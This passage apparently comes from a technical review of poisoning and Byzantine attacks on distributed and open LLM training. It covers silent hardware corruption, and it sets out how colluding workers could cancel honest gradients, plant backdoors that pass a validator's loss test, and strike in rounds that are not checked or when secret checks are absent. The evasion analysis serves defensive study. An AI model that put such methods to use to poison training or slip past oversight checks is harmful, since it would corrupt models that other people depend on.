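| At random | Averaging clearly worst | Nearly all rules close to training without attack |
| Moderately uneven | FABA and LFighter best | All close on MNIST; averaging, FABA and LFighter best on CIFAR10 |
| One class per worker | Averaging best | Averaging best; trimmed mean failed |

LFighter, a defence against label poisoning, sorts the workers' gradients into clusters and discards the ones that look poisoned. When each worker held data from only one class, ξ was close to A, as the theory requires for averaging to be the best choice.

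Even then, averaging did best only in comparison with the other rules, since every rule fell short of the accuracy without an attack. Part of this gap comes from the design of the test, which gives each worker one class, so the poisoned worker has all the examples of its class. If the server had identified and excluded that worker, the model would still have had no correct examples of that class to learn from. The division is also extreme, and most real groups of clients probably have data that overlap more. For the moderately uneven division, the evidence does not clearly favour averaging.

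### Can false data imitate a harmful gradient?

Label poisoning with a fixed set of classes is a mild attack. A more capable attacker might choose its data so that a correctly computed gradient is harmful. Bareilles and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Farhadkhani and colleagues and a later one by Bouaziz and colleagues as evidence that data poisoning and gradient attacks can be equivalent. If so, a worker could do much of what a Byzantine worker does while still following the protocol.

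The one-parameter model from the beginning shows how this can happen. It predicts 2x for an example whose true value is 6, and honest training ends at x = 3. Suppose that four honest workers have this example and a fifth is trying to make training end at x = 1. At x = 1, the honest slopes are −8 each and sum to −32, so the fifth worker has to send +32 to keep the model there.

The fifth worker can do this by changing the true value in its example from 6 to −14. Its slope at x = 1 is then 2 × (2 + 14) = 32. The five values now have a mean of (4 × 6 − 14)/5 = 2, so the model settles where 2x = 2, at x = 1. After this one change, the fifth worker computes every gradient correctly and doesn't have to change its data again.

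This works for three reasons. The attacker can choose any label, including one far outside the normal range. It knows enough about the honest workers' data to calculate which label it needs. The loss is convex, so training is certain to find the point where the slopes cancel. Among 1,000 workers, the attacker would need a label of −3,994 because it has to offset more honest workers, just as a Byzantine worker needs a longer vector when there are more honest ones.

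If labels must be between 0 and 10, the worst the fifth of five workers can do is move the model from 3 to 2.4. Peng and colleagues' assumption that A is bounded therefore holds for classification with a fixed set of labels and a limited range of pixel values, but it can fail when labels are unrestricted numbers. In federated learning, the server cannot inspect the data, but it can still limit the size of the vectors it receives.

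Imitation is harder with neural networks because the attacker has to search for inputs whose gradient resembles the vector it wants, and that gradient changes as the model changes. To imitate a gradient attack closely, it would need to know the current model and replace its data during training, which Shejwalkar and colleagues' data-poisoning attacker cannot do. Some gradients are also impossible to produce from data. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its slope with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, so no choice of data gives a slope of 50, but a Byzantine worker can send 50.

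A small shift in the average can be enough for an attacker with a more specific goal than low accuracy. The limit of (f/n) × A applies to the gradient as a whole, not to the model's output on a particular input. If honest data contain almost nothing like that input, honest gradients do little to correct a small push repeated over many rounds. Bareilles and colleagues also cite work on large language models in which poisoning takes a nearly constant number of samples, so even a small share of false data can be harmful. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a single attacker, sending harmful vectors under plain averaging, made the model misclassify one chosen example every time.

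## Do faults and attackers in today's large training runs resemble the model?

Processors in large training runs sometimes compute wrong gradients without raising an error. Most of the errors researchers have measured are small, but in simulations, one flipped bit can produce an enormous gradient. Deliberate attacks are mainly a concern in open runs, where strangers supply the gradients. Two open runs in 2026 trained language models with billions of parameters, and both still relied on averaging.

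### How often hardware computes wrong results

Most hardware failures stop a program or raise an error, but in silent data corruption a processor returns a wrong result and training continues with it. The causes include manufacturing defects, ageing, heat and radiation. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) points out that computer memory usually has error-correcting codes, but these cannot catch a mistake made during a calculation.

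*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from two large runs. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent corruption, and Google estimated that silent corruption occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. The Llama 3 run used 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs), so six events in 54 days is about one for every 400 years of GPU time. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in that run, so silent corruption was the known cause of about one in 70. Meta's count leaves out any corruption that nobody noticed.

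In runs of this size, a worker is usually a group of GPUs that together hold one copy of the model. A single defective GPU can therefore corrupt the whole group's gradient before it goes into the average.

*SDCs in the Wild* (2026) examines defective GPUs at ByteDance. Defects often developed as the GPUs aged, and a GPU could pass general stress tests but fail on particular training data. This fits the Byzantine model, in which a machine can behave correctly for a thousand rounds and then go wrong. To find the defective GPU, ByteDance's system replays the exact training job and data on which the failure occurred, and it has handled 40 incidents this way.

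### Fifteen faulty machines

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn after they failed tests for silent corruption. Some had passed at first and failed only after use in training. The researchers paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, with the same data and order of operations. All the healthy machines gave identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty machine.

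Errors build up during training, so Ma and colleagues separated their effects by correcting the faulty machine at different points:

- **After each part of the network.** The healthy machine's results replaced the faulty machine's before the next calculation. Three machines made no errors in this test, while the worst got nearly 3 per cent of the values wrong in one type of calculation. Some values were wrong by a factor of more than a billion, but a number close to zero can be wrong by a huge factor and still hardly affect the gradient.
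- **After each training step.** Errors could build up within a step, but both machines started the next step with the same parameters. The largest gradient error in any step was 5.1 per cent of the true gradient's length. On 12 of the 15 machines, it never exceeded 2 per cent.
- **Never.** The faulty machine trained the model by itself. Its parameters drifted steadily away from the healthy machine's, although the training loss was almost the same.

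The parameters drifted at similar rates on most machines, even though some machines made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues suggest that a small error is enough to push training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface then determines how fast the paths separate. The new path does not necessarily lead to a worse model. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing language model on question-answering tasks, most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. These models' answers differed from the healthy model's no more than if the training examples had been in a different order.

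One faulty machine ruined the model it trained. The loss jumped near the end of training, and the final model got every question wrong on CosmosQA, a reading test on which the model from the healthy machine got 91 per cent right. Other machines had similar jumps earlier in training, which left time to recover. The 5.1 per cent limit comes from a different experiment, in which the parameters were reset after every step, so it does not apply to the ruined model.

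These errors are tiny compared with those the Byzantine model allows. To reverse the average of 100 workers, one Byzantine worker must send a vector that differs from the honest mean by 200 times the mean's length. If one of the 100 workers instead has a 5.1 per cent error in its gradient, the average changes by only about 0.05 per cent of that gradient's length. Ma and colleagues trained each model entirely on a faulty machine, so no healthy workers diluted the error.

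### One flipped bit

Real faults are hard to reproduce, so Altenbernd and colleagues simulated them by flipping bits during matrix multiplication. They trained models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters on a single GPU. Only flips in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its order of magnitude, had a measurable effect on the loss.

Errors were far more harmful in the backward pass, which computes the gradient, than in the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions. The gradient's length was normally about 2, but some errors in the backward pass raised it as high as 10¹⁹ or made it infinite. An accidental error can therefore produce a vector as extreme as those in the early experiments on Byzantine workers.

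Most training software already limits the gradient's length, but usually after averaging, which is much weaker than capping each worker's vector. Suppose that in the earlier round with five workers, an error turns the first entry of worker 5's gradient from 1 into a million. The average is then about (200,001, 2). Shortening it to length 1 gives (1, 0.00001), while the honest average would have become (0.45, 0.89). The step is no longer dangerously long, but the faulty worker has set its direction, and the second parameter hardly moves.

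When a gradient is infinite, the software divides by its length, so every entry becomes zero and the whole round's work is lost. Altenbernd and colleagues warn that one faulty worker could waste the work of thousands in this way, though they did not test it with several workers.

They also propose a way to detect harmful steps. Let R be the typical size of a parameter's change in a step, taken from whichever group of parameters changes most. The software flags a step if the change in R since the previous step is greater than

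μ / (α√ΔG)

where μ is the average change in R early in training, ΔG is the increase in the gradient's length, and α sets the sensitivity. With their choice of α = 0.05, if the gradient's length rises by 4, R must change by ten times the usual amount to raise an alarm. If the length rises by 400, the usual amount is enough. The software also flags any infinite gradient.

After an alarm, the software computes the step again. With faults about once every 100 steps, the final loss of the largest model rose from 3.26 to 3.34, and recomputation brought it back to 3.26. Detection slowed training by about 1 per cent. However, the researchers switched the faults off during recomputation. A permanently defective GPU might repeat its mistake, and a malicious worker could send the same vector again.

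### Errors that fade and errors that last

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, compared errors in different parts of a language model. In the attention mechanism of such models, queries and keys determine how much each word draws on the others, and values carry the information. Errors in the values caused large jumps in the loss that faded as training continued. Errors in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but caused the most lasting damage, so an operator who watches only for jumps in the loss could miss the worst errors.

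In the backward pass, the damage depended mainly on the size of the numbers. In the 16-bit format the researchers used, the first exponent bit of any number smaller than 2 is zero. Flipping that bit to one multiplies the number by 2¹²⁸, so a gradient entry of 0.001 becomes about 3 × 10³⁵. For numbers of 2 or more, the same flip shrinks the number almost to zero, which does little harm.

Xia and colleagues therefore multiply the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divide the gradients by 2¹⁵ afterwards. The entry of 0.001 becomes about 33 during the calculation, so flipping its first exponent bit now reduces it to almost zero. TrainSDC also computes the queries and keys a second time and checks for unusual values elsewhere.

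They tested it on six GPUs that averaged their gradients, with an error in almost every step. For a model with about a billion parameters, the final loss rose by the following amounts:

| Protection | 10 wrong values per event | 100,000 wrong values per event | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.017 | Training diverged | – |
| Check for infinite or undefined values | 0.017 | 0.118 | About 0% |
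| Altenbernd and colleagues' method | 0.011 | 0.005 | 12.1% |
| TrainSDC | About 0 | 0.0006 | 1.65% |

Altenbernd and colleagues' method worked well against large errors but missed much of the damage from small ones. It also added far more time than it had in their own tests. On a second model, TrainSDC added 6.76 per cent to the training time.

Both teams injected faults far more often than real hardware produces them. When Altenbernd and colleagues reduced the rate from every step to one step in a thousand, the loss after 1,000 steps was the same as without faults. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* uses real faulty hardware. It finds that the damage depends strongly on how stable the training is, and reports undefined values when larger models are trained.

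### Repeating the work instead of outvoting it

Repeating calculations is a simpler defence against hardware faults than a robust aggregation rule. Two healthy machines that run the same calculation on the same data can produce identical results, so any difference reveals an error. Ma and colleagues suggest adding one spare worker that repeats the calculation of a different worker at each step. With 100 workers, this adds about 1 per cent more computation and checks each worker about once every 100 steps. Repeating every calculation would at least double the computation.

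The spare worker would catch a GPU that fails often but would probably miss a single brief error. A malicious worker could also pass if it knew when the spare was checking it, but operators can reasonably assume that a defective machine isn't trying to avoid detection. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues) describes another system, which looks for corruption while training continues, and draws on 35 million GPU hours.

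### Covenant-72B

In an open run, a wrong gradient may be deliberate. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a model with 72 billion parameters that volunteers trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs could join through a blockchain called Bittensor, which rewarded them for useful work. At least 70 participants contributed. Each round went as follows:

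1. Every worker started from the same model and trained it for 30 steps on data assigned to that worker, which took about 20 minutes.
2. The worker subtracted its new parameters from the old ones. The resulting vector plays the role of a gradient.
3. To save bandwidth, the worker kept only the 64 largest entries in each block of 4,096 and rounded them to two bits each. It carried the remainder over to later rounds.
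4. The worker uploaded the compressed vector to online storage.
5. A validator scored the workers and selected at most 20 of them.
6. Every worker downloaded the selected vectors, rescaled them relative to their median length, averaged them and applied the same update.

The scoring system, Gauntlet, measures the loss on a small batch of data before and after applying a worker's vector, and gives better scores to vectors that lower the loss more. Testing every vector would take too long, so the validator tests only some workers in each round and keeps a running ranking of all of them. It also runs quick checks on every worker, such as whether the worker's model matches the shared one.

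A worker could try to earn rewards by copying another worker's vector. To discourage this, the validator compares how much the vector reduces the loss on the worker's assigned data and on other data. If the vector helps more on the other data, the worker probably didn't train on its own share and gets a negative score.

On average, 24.4 workers submitted vectors in each round and the validator selected 16.9 of them. The organisers kept more workers active than they needed so that others could replace any that left. The difference therefore doesn't measure how many workers were faulty or dishonest.

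### What scoring and rescaling leave open

Rescaling stops the simplest attack on averaging, in which one worker sends an enormous vector. It works like the length caps described earlier, but the limit depends on the vectors in each round.

As with a cap, colluding attackers can do more when honest vectors disagree. Suppose that all 20 selected vectors have length 1 after rescaling, and that the 16 honest ones are at right angles to one another, as unrelated vectors in many dimensions nearly are. The sum of the honest vectors then has length 4, and four attackers can cancel it by each sending a vector of length 1 in the opposite direction. They would need 32 B200 GPUs and four of the 20 places. Rare participation protects a federated system with a million phones, but it does not help here because each selected worker supplies about 5 per cent of the average.

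The attackers would need to know the honest vectors, as the omniscient adversary does. This is fairly realistic in this run, at least for workers that upload late, and more so than in most systems. All participants can see where the others store their vectors, and the check against copying is designed on the assumption that some will read them before submitting their own.

The validator's loss test is the main obstacle to such an attack, because a vector that points against all the honest ones should raise the loss. With trustworthy data, the validator could in principle reject harmful vectors even if most workers were Byzantine, which no rule based only on the submitted vectors can do.

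The test also has gaps. Because the validator tests only some workers each round, a worker could build up a good ranking and then send a harmful vector in a round when it is not tested. A vector with a hidden backdoor could pass the test if it also improves the model on ordinary text. The validator must also be as trustworthy as the server in the 2017 papers, because a dishonest validator could select only the attackers.

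### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, from 14 May to 23 June 2026. Over those 40 days, 176 operators contributed 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, and about 60 were active at a time. Avraham and colleagues call the run permissionless, but they relied on checks when participants joined and did not test each contribution's effect on the loss.

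The model was divided into seven consecutive stages. Pluralis ran the first and last on its own machines, and contributors could join only the five in between. Each of those five had four Pluralis machines and typically about a dozen contributors, all with their own copies of the stage. The workers in a stage trained their copies separately and averaged 5 per cent of the parameters every 20 steps, so averaging the whole stage took 400 steps. Only Pluralis machines computed these averages, mainly because contributors might disconnect.

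A central service called the Authorizer decided which machines could join. It checked that a machine had enough memory and a fast enough connection, that other machines could reach it, and that its owner had an identity that Pluralis could ban. It also checked that the machine was running an unmodified copy of the training software, which Avraham and colleagues justify by the risk of corrupted gradients and a poisoned model. An accepted machine received a signed credential, which other machines checked whenever it connected to them. Credentials expired quickly, so Pluralis could exclude a machine by not renewing its credential.

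The signatures prove that the Authorizer admitted a machine, but not that the machine sends correct values. Its owner might pass the software check and then alter the program or its memory. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the operator cannot directly confirm that an admitted machine is doing its assigned work. The software shuts down after certain errors, such as invalid gradients, but a malicious owner could disable the shutdown.

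If a Byzantine worker passed these checks, its values would enter a weighted average, so the 2017 lemma would apply. The worker could guess the others' values well because its own copy of the stage is nearly the same as theirs. Over 400 steps, it could set every parameter in the stage.

A robust aggregation rule would not fully solve this problem. Contributors outnumbered Pluralis machines by about three to one in the middle stages, so if most of them colluded, no rule based only on the vectors workers send could protect the average. A worker in a middle stage also passes its results to other stages, so false results could corrupt the gradients that honest machines compute. The standard model does not cover this case, because each worker in it only sends one vector to a server.

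### Secret checks

Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, propose that a validator secretly pick a worker, repeat part of its computation and compare the results. Workers are paid for the work they complete but don't know when a validator is checking them. This small-scale replication can expose a false result even if that result would lower the loss.

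Secrecy discourages workers that want to keep earning, but it may not stop one that only wants to do damage. If the validators watch five of 100 workers at a time, an attacker that cheats during a single period has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding them. Under plain averaging, one bad contribution can be enough. The three designs rely on different checks and trusted parties:

| | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B | IOTA |
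|---|---|---|---|
| Main check | Effect on the loss, then rescaling | Unmodified software and signed credentials | Secret repetition of some of the work |
| Who must be trustworthy | The validator | The Authorizer and Pluralis's averaging machines | The orchestrator, which directs the training, and the validators |
| Role of payment | Rewards good scores | Not part of the defence | Rewards completed work |
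| Main gap | Backdoors and attacks in untested rounds | Admitted machines that send false values | Attacks while nobody is watching |

### Attacks and tests in the open runs

Neither Lidin and colleagues nor Avraham and colleagues report a confirmed attempt to poison their model. Pluralis received 3.3 million requests to join from 612 internet addresses and turned down almost all of them, 89 per cent because the run was full. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of the rejections were for other specific problems, including outdated or modified software. Attackers may have modified some of the software, but other people may have modified it to get round the hardware requirements.

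The tests of Gauntlet covered mild faults. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), which introduced the system, simulated one worker that trained on extra data and another whose model was out of sync with the others. The paper also reports an open run that used Gauntlet to train a smaller model, with 1.2 billion parameters. These experiments did not include colluding workers that knew the scoring system and designed their vectors to defeat it.

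Avraham and colleagues made machines disconnect or stop responding during averaging. Training of a billion-parameter model slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85 per cent of the expected workers completed each round, and recovered after the faulty ones were removed. These are crash faults. They were also the most common problem in the real run, where machines left 607 times.

Both runs produced working models. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 is an older model, trained in data centres on nearly twice as much text. The training loss of Pluralis-8B stayed close to that of a comparable data-centre run. These results make large-scale sabotage unlikely, but a backdoor that affects only a few chosen inputs would barely change the loss or the test scores.
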